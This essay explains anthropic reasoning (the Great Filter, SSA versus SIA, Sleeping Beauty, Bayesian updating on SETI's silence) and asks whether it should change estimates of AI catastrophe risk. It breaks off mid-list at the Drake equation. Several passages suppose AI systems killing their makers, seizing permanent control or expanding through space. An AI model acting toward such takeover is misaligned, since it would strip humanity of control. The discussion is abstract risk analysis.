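# Should the Silent Sky and Our Own Survival Change How Cautiously AI Is Developed?

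## What is observed, what is inferred, and how evidence changes a probability

The Fermi observation is the fact that nobody has found a sign of any civilization beyond Earth. The name comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the question over lunch with colleagues in 1950. It began as a puzzle about life elsewhere, but since the late 1990s some economists and philosophers have also used it to reason about humanity's own future. The galaxy contains about 100 billion stars, many of them far older than the Sun. If civilizations at humanity's stage usually went on to spread through space, some trace of one ought to be visible by now. Perhaps they usually fail, then, and perhaps AI is one of the things that stop them. Arguments like this belong to anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist and from where and when they find themselves. (The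 word has no connection here with the company Anthropic.)

A risk analyst who wants to know how dangerous AI development is would normally study it directly, by examining what the systems can do, how well their developers can monitor and correct them, and what has already gone wrong. Suppose the analyst has done this and settled on a probability of catastrophe. Should our failure to detect alien civilizations change that probability? This is an ordinary question about evidence, and much of it can be answered with arithmetic.

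### What astronomers have seen

Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, counts more than 200 searches since the first in 1960, with no confirmed detection. The largest program, Breakthrough Listen, started in 2015 with $100 million in funding, and Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?*, from November 2026, confirms that it has not found extraterrestrial intelligence. Its best candidate was a narrow, drifting radio tone from the direction of Proxima Centauri, which passed every check the team then had. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, explain that similar signals appeared when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, so the source had to be human. In September, Starr (2026), in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*, reported on the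 latest tone to attract attention, which came from the direction of a red dwarf called K2-155. The search's own paper, *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures* (2026), ranks it as a low-priority candidate and describes interference or an instrumental fault as the more likely origin.

Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, gives one of the tighter limits on how common alien transmitters could be. The survey covered more than 70,000 stars, and all of its roughly 100 million candidate signals came from human technology. At 95% confidence, fewer than 6.3 in every 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years host a transmitter that the survey could detect and that beams continuously toward Earth. But this limit applies only to transmitters with more than 2,000 times the effective power of the Arecibo planetary radar. The survey could detect a transmitter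 as powerful as Arecibo only within 415 light-years. A civilization like ours on the far side of the galaxy could be transmitting now, or could have died out long ago, and nobody on Earth would know. Grimaldi notes that searchers have covered a minute part of the space of possible signals, and that their failure limits how common detectable technology is without showing that nobody is there.

Nobody has watched a civilization beyond Earth fail or found the ruins of one. Researchers in this literature infer such failures in three steps. They reason from the empty sky to the rarity of civilizations that expand, from that rarity to a low success rate among civilizations at our stage, and from that low rate to a cause. Any one of these steps can be wrong even if the others are right.

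### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson gave the inference its usual form in *The Great Filter* (1998). Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and Hanson sees no good reason for our descendants to stop at the edge of the solar system, so long as they remain competitive enough that a few can leave even when most would rather stay. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that self-copying probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or within about twenty million at a hundredth. Some planets have had a head start of billions of years, so one expansionist civilization would have been enough to fill the galaxy by now. Yet Jupiter is intact, and astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see with ordinary lifeless physics.

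The Great Filter is whatever combination of steps makes it very rare for a lifeless planet to give rise to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Hanson lists the stages, in order, as the right kind of star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies, big-brained tool users, humanity's present position and a colonization explosion. The early filter is the part before humanity's present stage, and the late filter is the part after it.

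Some astronomers object that the search has barely begun, so there is nothing yet to explain. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) answer in *The Great Filter* that a colonization explosion would have been conspicuous without much of a search. That seems right if expansion visibly alters what it touches, but the argument doesn't rule out a civilization that spread quietly.

The filter has to be enormous. Hanson imagines eleven hurdles, each cleared by about one candidate in a hundred. The chance of clearing all eleven is then about 10⁻²², which, as Wilman and colleagues point out, means roughly one success among the 10²² stars in the observable universe. Ten of the hurdles are behind us. To clear the eleventh, humanity must avoid both destroying itself soon and permanently banning colonization. Even with nearly all of the filter in the past, humanity's chance of doing so is only about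 one in a hundred. Hanson divides the filter evenly as an illustration, and expects biology to account for most of it.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu simplifies the trade-off between past and future to two numbers. Let p be the probability that a given star produces a human-stage civilization, meaning a technological civilization that cannot yet expand into space on a large scale. Let q be the probability that such a civilization, or what it builds, goes on to expand through space. Among 10²² stars, the expected number of expanding civilizations is 10²² × p × q, and an empty sky suggests that this is not much more than one.

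Suppose p × q is fixed at 10⁻²². If p is 10⁻²⁰, q is one in a hundred. If p is 10⁻¹², ten billion human-stage civilizations arise and q is one in ten billion. Making the early filter ten times weaker therefore makes the late filter ten times stronger. This is why Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. Life that arose there independently would suggest that life starts easily, and a fossil vertebrate would suggest that nearly all the early steps are easy.

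That inference depends on holding p fixed. The empty sky sets an upper limit on p × q but no lower limit. If p is 10⁻³⁰, q can be anything up to 1 and the sky would look just as empty. Both filters could also be severe, as Bostrom allows. We can't infer anything about q without judging how plausible the different values of p are, and biologists disagree about that by many orders of magnitude.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

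Even a firm estimate of q would not answer the analyst's question, because q measures expansion and the analyst is worried about extinction and permanent loss of control. Extinction means that no humans remain. Permanent loss of control means that AI systems decide what happens to humanity and humans can never regain that power, though they may all still be alive. Non-expansion means that neither humanity nor anything it builds spreads visibly through space, and it is the only one of the three outcomes that explains an empty sky.

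An AI that kills its makers and then builds power plants around the nearby stars cannot be the Great Filter, because it adds to the activity we could see in the sky. The EA Forum's topic page on the filter makes the same argument about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves. We see no more trace of one in the sky than we do of living aliens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from engineering, arguing that it is hard to explain why a civilization with advanced AI and self-running industry would not send out at least some quiet probes.

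A civilization could also survive without ever becoming visible to others. Hanson considers the possibility that travel between the stars is too hard, in which case humanity might survive well and never get far. A lasting ban on colonization would look the same from a distance. Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails what Earth-originating intelligent life could become, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. It does not cover an ordinary collapse like that of the Romans or the Maya. Such collapses would not explain the silence, because some planets are billions of years older than Earth, and a civilization on one of them could fall a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago.

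Here, an AI catastrophe means human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by AI, whether or not the AI then expands into space. q might be low because of physics, which would have no bearing on whether AI catastrophes happen. An AI catastrophe could also happen on every inhabited planet without lowering q.

### Updating with odds

How far a piece of evidence should move a probability is a matter for Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to handle in odds:

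posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability you gave one hypothesis before seeing the evidence, divided by the probability you gave its rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* illustrates this with urns of numbered balls. In a smaller version, an urn holds either 10 or 100 balls, numbered from 1 upward, and you think the two equally likely. You draw number 7. The chance of drawing it is 1 in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls and 1 in 100 if it holds 100, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds that the urn holds 10 balls rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. If you had started with odds of 1:20, the same draw would have raised them to 10:20, a probability of one in three. The evidence is equally strong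 in both cases, but the resulting probability also depends on the odds you started with.

An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a probability unchanged, however striking the evidence feels. The empty sky should raise the analyst's probability that AI is very dangerous only if an empty sky is more likely when that is true than when it is false.

### When the evidence needs an observer

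Some evidence looks informative but has a likelihood ratio of 1. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* uses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. You catch a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, with a net that cannot catch anything smaller. This is not evidence that the pond has no small fish, because you would have caught a hundred long fish either way.

An observation selection effect is a limit on what anyone can observe that comes from the conditions an observer needs in order to exist. Every observer will find that intelligent life arose on their home planet, whether this happens on one planet in ten or one in a million billion. So the fact that it evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily. The primer describes a thought experiment in which you poll all the intelligent beings in the cosmos by telepathy. Each would report that intelligent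 life had arisen on their planet, and unless you knew how many had replied, or how many planets there were, you would learn nothing about how often it fails to arise.

This reasoning doesn't hold if a hypothesis makes intelligent life so rare that it would probably arise nowhere in the universe. Our existence does count against a hypothesis like that. A few philosophers dispute even the basic case, because they think the fact that needs explaining is life on this planet in particular. On the majority view, though, the existence of life on Earth doesn't rule out a severe early filter.

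### Two rules and a coin

After identifying a selection effect, we still have to choose between two competing rules for calculating with it. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you had been drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which might be all humans or all beings able to follow an argument. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give a hypothesis weight in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it implies.

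*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) separates them with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, with the rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the rooms, but you have not yet looked at the number on your door. How probable is heads?

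On SSA, the probability of heads is 1/2 before you look at your number. The coin was fair, and you would be a random occupant on either outcome, so you have learned nothing that favors one. Then you look, and your number is among the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1/100, if it landed tails. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, which moves the odds of heads from 1:1 to 100:1, a probability of about 99%.

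Under SIA, the starting odds are different because tails puts a thousand people in your situation and heads only ten. Before you see your room number, the odds of heads to tails are 1:100, so heads has a probability of about 1%. Seeing the number multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio of 100, which returns them to 1:1. You can also get this result directly, because exactly ten people are in rooms 1 to 10 whichever way the coin fell.

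| | Heads, before you see your room number | Heads, once you know it is among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101, about 0.99 |
| SIA | 1/101, about 0.01 | 1/2 |

The room number has the same force under both rules. What they disagree about is whether your being there at all is evidence for the crowded outcome. Each rule also passes through a moment of near certainty about a fair coin that you have not seen, which is where many of the objections to both of them begin. (The label SIA varies a little. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) uses it, as here, for the whole calculation, which Bostrom calls SIA and SSA combined.)

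Under SSA, the answer can depend on the reference class. Olum changes the story so that tails produces ten humans in the first ten rooms and 990 chimpanzees in the rest. You are a human in a low-numbered room. The probability of heads is again about 99% if your reference class includes chimpanzees, but stays at 1/2 if it doesn't. SIA gives 1/2 in either case, because the number of humans in your position is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails.

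Three facts about humanity can be treated the same way. The first is that we have seen no sign of other civilizations. The second is our place in time, which includes both when we live in the history of the universe and our birth rank. Roughly 60 billion people were born before those now alive, which puts us somewhere in the middle of all humans if the species ends soon and very early if it lasts. The third is that humanity has survived so far, which nobody would be here to observe if it had not.

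## The rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence

In the numbered-rooms example, SSA made you 99% sure that a fair coin had landed heads, and SIA left you at 1/2. Nothing you could find in the room would show which answer is right, so philosophers test the rules on cases where most people feel sure of the answer. Both rules give absurd answers in some of these cases, which has led philosophers to propose several replacements.

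### Why anyone accepts self-sampling

The case for SSA begins with a problem for science in general. In a big enough universe, some observer has made almost every possible mistake. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, estimates that nearly any given observation has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of being spoiled by fraud, noise or faulty equipment, and thinks the observable universe quite likely holds more than a billion inhabited planets. The fact that some observer has measured a certain value is therefore almost no evidence that the value is correct, because somebody would have measured it whatever the true value was. Under SSA, your own measurement is still evidence, because if you are a random draw from all observers, and most observers' instruments work, then yours probably did too.

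A second argument comes from betting. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher John Leslie in which three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand people receive one in a later century. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which century they live in should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald does so, all but three win. Ćirković counts success in bets like this among the main reasons for SSA. He adds that we know very little about how observers arise, and so should not be quick to think ourselves special.

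But both arguments support something that is also part of SIA. SIA and SSA divide your belief among the observers within a single world in the same way. They differ only in that SSA gives a hypothesis no extra probability for implying more people, on the ground that you would have found yourself existing either way.

### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known argument against that ground is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The problem is to decide how probable she should then think heads is.

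The philosopher David Lewis answered 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty, who knew all along that she would wake up, has learned nothing. Adam Elga answered 1/3 because tails produces two awakenings and heads only one, so over many repetitions a third of the awakenings follow heads. Elga's argument is SIA applied to awakenings instead of people.

Neal tests the two answers with a bet that Beauty may take at each awakening. It pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. If she thinks heads has probability 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. But if she accepts at every awakening, she gains $4 when the coin lands tails, because she bets twice, and loses $3 when it lands heads. She can already see on Sunday that she will want to accept. This is good evidence about how she should bet but weaker evidence about what she should believe, because tails also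 doubles the number of bets, and someone who answers 1/2 can allow for that when betting. Anthropic decision theory makes use of this difference between betting and belief.

A different test seems harder for Lewis. Suppose the researchers now tell Beauty that it is Monday. This was certain if the coin landed heads and only half likely if it landed tails, so a credence in heads that started at 1/2 rises to 2/3. Yet the coin is fair, and she knows nothing about the toss that an outsider wouldn't. If she starts at 1/3, she ends at 1/2. Bostrom defends 1/2 both before and after the news, but then Beauty has to give up the standard way of updating her beliefs.

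Some people distrust the problem because it involves memory erasure. Neal has a version without it. A sailor visits two ports, and in each a woman wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he has one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not yet opened. If it lands tails, he has one child with each woman. You are a child of this sailor and know all of this except the order of the cities. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child on heads and was certain to have one on tails. The odds of heads to tails are therefore 1:2, and the probability that you are an only child is 1/3. Your mother, whose own existence was never in question, would calculate the same probability.

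A reader may see no way to resist that answer for the sailor's child and still doubt that it carries over to the cosmos. The sailor had two particular women to choose between. SIA requires something similar for everyone, as if the universe filled its places from a stock of possible people, so that each of them had a better chance of existing in a more crowded universe. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, calls the motivation for SIA shaky for this reason. Even if the story about possible people were true, you might be entitled to take your own existence for granted, in which case your existence would not be evidence for anything. Many people first took SIA seriously because it exactly cancels the doomsday argument.

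### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is that it seems absurd to settle a question of physics by counting observers. He imagines a "presumptuous philosopher" comparing two theories of the universe that fit the data equally well. One implies about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA can conclude, without any experiment, that the first theory is a trillion times more probable. If an experiment then favors the second, the philosopher can still believe the first, because the chance that fraud, incompetence or bad luck produced the result is much greater than one in a trillion.

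Neal replies that the answer depends on why one theory implies more observers. In 1983 Marochnik proposed that planets like Earth can form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone holds a tenth of the stars, and a rival theory allows such planets everywhere. If the two theories start out equally plausible, SIA lowers the zone theory's odds to 1:10. Astronomers then find that the Sun lies inside the zone, as Marochnik reported. This finding was certain if the zone theory is true and had a probability of 1/10 if its rival is true, so the odds return to 1:1. Under SSA, the odds start at 1:1 and the finding raises them to 10:1 in favor of the zone theory.

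To judge between these results, Neal imagines that a dozen or so minds made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. The ones in the Sun notice that it has an inhabited planet, which for them is ordinary evidence and lowers the odds of the zone theory by a factor of ten. When they learn that the Sun lies in the zone, they return to even odds. They reach SIA's numbers without treating their own existence as evidence. Returning to even odds also makes sense by itself. Finding a fish in an acidic lake, for example, doesn't help you tell whether it lives only in acidic lakes.

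A defender of SSA can bring the plasma minds into line by putting them in the same reference class as us. But then the plasma minds must favor the zone theory before seeing any evidence, just because it makes a random observer more likely to be a plasma mind. That seems at least as presumptuous as the philosopher's reasoning.

The reply does not extend to theories that disagree about the size of the universe, and Neal thinks no clear conclusion follows for those. Hypotheses about the Great Filter, however, are mostly about density, since they agree on how many stars there are and differ on how often a star produces a civilization. The presumptuous philosopher is therefore a weaker objection to SIA here than in cosmology, and it is not enough on its own to dismiss SIA's bearing on the late filter. A factor of a trillion is still harder to accept than a factor of ten, and Neal concedes that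 some unease may remain.

### Infinite universes

SIA weights a theory in proportion to its number of observers, so a theory with infinitely many observers gets infinite weight. No finite amount of evidence for a finite universe could outweigh that. SIA also cannot determine which of two infinite universes is more probable, because one infinity divided by another has no definite value. Cosmologists take infinite universes seriously. According to Neal, theories in which the early universe expanded rapidly (inflation) generally imply that it is infinite. SSA does not entirely avoid the problem, because, as Thomas notes, there is no fully reasonable way to draw at random from an infinite set.

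Ćirković tries to use cosmology against SIA more directly. An event horizon is a boundary from beyond which nothing can ever reach us. If we count only observers whose influence could ever reach us, a horizon reduces their number, so SIA favors a universe without one. Since 1998, however, the evidence has pointed to a universe with an event horizon. This does not refute SIA, which makes such a universe less probable without ruling it out, and a supporter can decline to count observers in that way.

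### Whom to count

SSA's most serious cost is the reference class. Neal shows this by giving Beauty a companion, the Prince, whom the researchers wake on both days whatever the coin does, again erasing his memory of Monday. He wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too. That was half likely on heads and certain on tails, so he puts heads at 1/3. The two of them have the same information and can talk it over, so they ought to agree. What SSA tells Beauty depends on which awakenings she counts:

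- If she counts only her own, heads has probability 1/2 and she disagrees with the Prince.
- If she counts his as well, heads produces three awakenings, one of them hers, and tails produces four, two of them hers. The odds of heads are 1/3 to 1/2, which gives a probability of 2/5. The Prince gets 2/5 too if he uses the same class.
- If she counts every awakening of every human being, the answer is almost exactly 1/3.

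So Sleeping Beauty does not refute SSA outright, because a broad enough reference class gives the answer that most of SSA's critics want. But SSA gives three different probabilities for the same coin depending on the class, and nobody has found a principle for choosing the class that most philosophers accept. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a prior probability, on which reasonable people differ. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas whether to count chimpanzees, or descendants with computers in their brains, is at most an ethical judgment and should not affect what we expect to happen. Bostrom's refined version of SSA replaces observers with "observer-moments", brief stretches of a person's experience, but it also needs a reference class.

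SIA gave the same answer in the numbered rooms whether or not chimpanzees counted, because the size of the reference class cancels out. Suppose a hypothesis puts 1,000 observers in the class, ten of whom have exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the hypothesis's weight by 1,000, and the chance that a random member has your evidence is 10 in 1,000, so the product is ten. If the class grows to a million but the same ten observers have your evidence, the product is still ten. Only the number of observers with your evidence matters, as long as the class includes all of them.

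SSA can also seem to give people strange powers of prediction. In a simplified version of an example that Ćirković takes from Bostrom, a world government learns that a nearby gamma-ray burst has a 90% chance of striking human settlements. It resolves that, if the burst strikes, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who ever live by a thousand. For people alive at the time, being so early would then be a thousand times less likely if the burst strikes than if it doesn't. SSA therefore cuts the odds of a strike from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of just under 1%, because of a plan for what to do afterward. Ćirković replies that this involves no contradiction, because nobody can use the link to prevent its own cause, as a time traveler would by killing an ancestor. That seems right, but it shows only that the result is coherent, which is a weak reason to let SSA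 guide beliefs about catastrophes.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal regards both rules as makeshift and instead proposes conditioning on everything you know except indexical facts, which are facts you need a word like "I", "here" or "now" to state. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning. Your evidence is then that the universe contains someone with all your memories, including trivial ones like the name of your kindergarten teacher.

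The trivial memories affect the result of the calculation. Suppose an experimenter has recruited between 1 and 20 people, and you think each number equally likely. Each person sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails, and have to estimate how many people are taking part.

Neal conditions on the fact that somebody recorded this sequence who also has your age, your schooling and your taste in food. If you conditioned only on somebody having recorded the sequence, your answer would depend on how rare the sequence is. It shouldn't, since you were going to record some sequence anyway. Any one participant has a tiny probability ε of matching your personal details and a 1/8 chance of recording the sequence, so the probability of both is ε/8. For n participants, the probability that somebody does both is almost exactly n times as large. The factor of ε/8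 is the same for every n and cancels, so the probability of n participants is n/210, where 210 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20. This ranges from about 0.5% for one participant to 9.5% for twenty.

SIA gives the same result, and it agrees with Neal's method in other cases too, as long as the universe is not so vast that your memories occur twice. Neal's method also solves the problem of mistaken observers, which seemed to make SSA necessary. Someone with all your memories, including the memory of a particular measurement, is much more likely to exist if the measurement was right.

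The silly theory that bacteria are intelligent shows most clearly how Neal's method differs from the older rules. There are about 10²¹ bacteria for every human. Under SSA, this ratio counts heavily against the theory, because if bacteria were intelligent, you would almost certainly have been one. SIA adds a factor of 10²¹ in the theory's favor, which cancels the penalty from SSA. Neal's method uses neither factor, because intelligent bacteria would not make your memories any more likely to exist.

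The method fails in an infinite universe. Someone with your memories is then certain to exist on every hypothesis, so their existence is not evidence for any hypothesis over another. Neal calculates that a second person with your memories would be likely only if the universe were roughly 10 to the power of 30 billion times larger than the part we can observe. For now, he advises ignoring infinity, as everyone does in daily life. This is sensible enough in practice, but it leaves the method without a foundation if the universe is infinite.

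### Existing and being selected

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find Neal's method as presumptuous as SIA. They imagine a woman called Alice who has spent her life in a jail cell and wonders how often life arises on habitable planets. At first she spreads her belief evenly over the orders of magnitude. When she conditions on the existence of someone with her memories, she becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand, which would mean the Milky Way is full of life, even though she has never looked outside.

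Their alternative, full indexical conditioning, adds as a second piece of evidence that Alice exists and is the one selected from all existing observers.

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(exists) × P(selected | exists)

The first factor is Neal's and the second resembles SSA. No real lottery takes place. Brewer and colleagues suggest imagining a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories, but who cannot predict which observer the user will be.

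They illustrate the method with two countries. Alice was born in Wales and has no idea how many people live there or in the USA. Each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of being exactly Alice, so the probability that she exists is ε times the population of Wales. Given that she exists, the probability of selecting her is 1 divided by the combined population of both countries. Multiplying the two probabilities and dropping the constant ε leaves the Welsh share of the combined population. If Alice began by thinking every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The USA is in fact larger, so the evidence has misled her, as any sample of one can.

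The two factors cancel in the case of life in the universe. If there are M observers, Alice exists with probability εM and is selected with probability 1/M, so the product is ε whether M is one or a trillion. This agrees with the majority view that our existence is evidence only against hypotheses that make it likely there would be no observers at all.

Since the second factor refers to a reference class, Brewer and colleagues need to show that the choice of class is harmless. Suppose Alice is drawn from the combined population of the United Kingdom and North America. The calculation now gives the Welsh share of that larger population, which equals the Welsh share of the UK multiplied by the UK's share of the total. Brewer and colleagues conclude that a wider class only brings more shares into the calculation, and that any class large enough for the question leads to the same conclusions.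 To estimate what share of the UK is Welsh, for example, Alice needs a class that includes at least the UK. If she counts only herself, the second factor disappears and she is using Neal's method.

They present this as an intuitive argument and leave the formal theory for later, but it does not seem to hold in general. It works if Alice's beliefs about one share are independent of her beliefs about the others. If they are linked, an extra term enters the calculation, as an appendix to the paper shows, and that term can be large. Suppose a thousand planets have animals, and civilizations arise on one of them under the first hypothesis and on a hundred under the second. If the reference class contains only members of civilizations, Alice is a hundred times more likely to exist under the second hypothesis but a hundred times less likely to be selected, so the odds between the hypotheses don't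 change. If the class contains all animals, its size is nearly the same under both, and the odds shift towards the second by a factor of a hundred. The answer to this question about the early filter therefore depends on whether the reference class includes animals.

### Starting from known chances

Thomas begins with a principle that hardly anyone disputes, that your beliefs should match the known chances. If you know that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, and know nothing about how it fell, your confidence in heads should be 1/2. He argues that this principle is meant for people in ordinary circumstances, who know who they are and roughly when they live. We then have to work out from their case what someone should believe when they don't know which observer they are.

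If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she knows exactly where she is on either result of the toss, so heads has probability 1/2. Before learning this, she must therefore have thought "heads and Monday" as likely as "tails and Monday". If she learns instead that the truth is either "heads and Monday" or "tails and Tuesday", she again knows where she is on either result, so heads has probability 1/2 and these two possibilities must also have been equally likely. On waking, then, all three possibilities are equally likely. Only one of them includes heads, so heads has probability 1/3. Thomas gets the same answer as SIA without treating anyone's existence as evidence and without a reference class.

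In the numbered rooms, someone who has seen the number on their door knows which person they are whichever way the coin fell. They should therefore give heads its known chance of 1/2, not SSA's 99%. But this answer implies that, before looking at the number, they should be about 99% sure of tails. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts this implication. If a coin toss affects how many people will ever live, a person who knows who they are and a person who doesn't cannot both match their belief to the chance. Thomas has the first person match it, and is content to "let the chips fall where they may" in the second person's "bizarre situation".

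This looks like the best-motivated of the rules where it applies, but it needs a known chance. It therefore suits a hazard with a measurable rate better than the question of how easily life begins, whose chances nobody knows. Thomas suggests extending it by arguing that when we call two theories equally plausible, we usually speak as people who already know who we are, so the judgment needs no further correction. That is reasonable, though it depends on what people have in mind when they make such judgments. Thomas also acknowledges a problem with very large universes. If one hypothesis implies many near-perfect copies of you and your surroundings, your evidence no longer identifies a single person, and the principle gives that hypothesis extra weight. He accepts this but finds it the least satisfying part of his view.

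### Is this only a sampling problem?

Burock doubts that these puzzles depend on observers. If we replace the people who have emeralds with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in another, and you have one ball from an unknown group, the chance that it came from the larger group is still 5,000 in 5,003. Burock argues that the puzzles are hard because nobody has said how the selection works, and that statisticians have long studied such problems without mentioning consciousness.

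Burock illustrates the point with wolves. Suppose a forest contains a single pack, of either five or ten wolves with equal probability, and a guide will show you a wolf either way. You learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing one. If the forest instead contains both packs and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to belong to the larger pack. SIA's weighting fits the second case, and Burock thinks the presumptuous philosopher wrongly applies it to the first, because only one universe exists and you were going to observe yourself in it whichever one it was.

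A defender can accept most of this. It doesn't count against a rule for sampling people that it also works on balls, and the sailor's child is already an ordinary sampling problem. The argument is weakest where it relies on the guarantee. If the forest contains one pack and you run into a wolf while out walking, the encounter is evidence for a larger pack, even though the pack's size was settled long before you arrived. So we still have to decide whether our existence is more like meeting the wolf the guide had promised or meeting one by chance. Burock answers that the actual universe is settled, but the sailor's coin was settled too. His distinction clarifies the disagreement between SSA and SIA but doesn't resolve it.

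Burock also argues that experiences that cannot be told apart, like identical marbles, should not count as separate outcomes, and that nobody can assemble private experiences into a set and count them. Neal replies to the first point that two awakenings are never quite identical, if only because a fly on the wall crawls up on one day and down on the other. The second point is harder to dismiss. Azhar and Linnemann (2024), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, argue that current physical theories cannot define "observer" precisely. They would replace it with a physical condition from which observers might arise, such as a certain pattern of small density differences in the early universe. Such a condition is enough to warn about selection effects, which requires only some idea of the conditions we need, but it does not provide the count of observers that both SSA and SIA need.

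| Rule | Does it favor worlds with more observers? | Does it need a reference class? |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | No, provided there is at least one | Yes, and the answer can change with it |
| SIA | Yes, in proportion to the number in your situation | No, because the class cancels out |
| Full non-indexical conditioning (Neal) | Yes, until someone with your memories is certain to exist | No |
| Full indexical conditioning (Brewer and colleagues) | No, provided there is at least one | Yes, though its authors say any large enough class will do |
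| Known chances first (Thomas) | Only while your evidence fits more than one observer | No |

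## The empty sky and our early arrival, on ordinary Bayesian reasoning

Much of what we can learn about q from the empty sky comes from ordinary updating on evidence, which SSA and SIA share. So for now we can treat our own existence as evidence only that p, the chance that a planet produces a human-stage civilization, isn't so low that nobody would exist anywhere.

### Whether finding alien life would be bad news

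Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile because life there would suggest that the early steps are easy, which would point to a severe late filter. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this argument with a statistical model. As before, the silence suggests that N × p × q is not a large number, where N is now the number of planets that could support life, perhaps 10²². To allow for the discovery of primitive life, they split p into r, the probability that a planet develops life at about the level of an amoeba, and s, the probability that such life goes on to produce a civilization like ours.

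Each planet is then an independent trial that yields an expanding civilization with probability rsq. The sky is silent if all N trials fail, which has probability (1 − rsq)ᴺ. Finding microbes on one planet counts as a success with probability r, and finding a civilization at our level counts as a success with probability rs. Verendel and Häggström don't count life on Earth as a success, because they treat it as a selection effect, though they regard the point as unsettled.

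The answer depends on the prior for r, s and q. They tried three:

- In the uniform prior, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others.
- In the independent log-uniform prior, each factor is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Their reason for trying it is that life may need the chance assembly of one long RNA molecule, which could easily make r smaller than 10⁻⁵⁰. The uniform prior gives that possibility a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰.
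- In the correlated prior, the factors are log-uniform but all three are equal. Some universes may be good at producing complexity of every kind, and others sterile at every stage.

Setting N to 10²² in their model gives the following expected values of q (the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities).

| Prior | After the silence alone | After also finding microbes on one planet | After also finding one human-stage civilization |
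|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4% | 2% | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Independent log-uniform | 0.42% | 0.35% | about 10⁻²¹ |
| Correlated log-uniform | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Alien life is bad news under either independent prior, as Hanson and Bostrom said, but good news under the correlated prior, because it suggests that we live in a universe where every step is easier. Verendel and Häggström find the correlated prior too extreme to be a very good choice. But they prove that alien life is still good news if you mix in a little of the uniform prior, so that no combination of values is ruled out.

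Under the independent log-uniform prior, finding microbes would lower the expected value of q by only about a sixth, since the steps between microbes and people could still be hard enough to explain the silence. Finding a civilization at our own stage would be terrible news under the same prior, because only q would be left to explain the silence. The good news in the bottom row is limited because, if all three factors are equal, each must account for a third of the filtering, and humanity's chance of expanding stays below one in ten million whatever we find.

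The effect of the silence also depends on the prior. It lowers the expected value of q from 50% to 4% under the uniform prior, but only from 0.43% to 0.42% under the independent log-uniform one, because someone who thinks the early steps might be almost impossibly hard already expects an empty sky.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Most people who find the silence puzzling did not expect it, often because of a calculation called the Drake equation. It estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

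- the rate at which stars form
- the fraction of stars with planets
- the number of habitable planets in each such system
- the fraction of those planets that develop life
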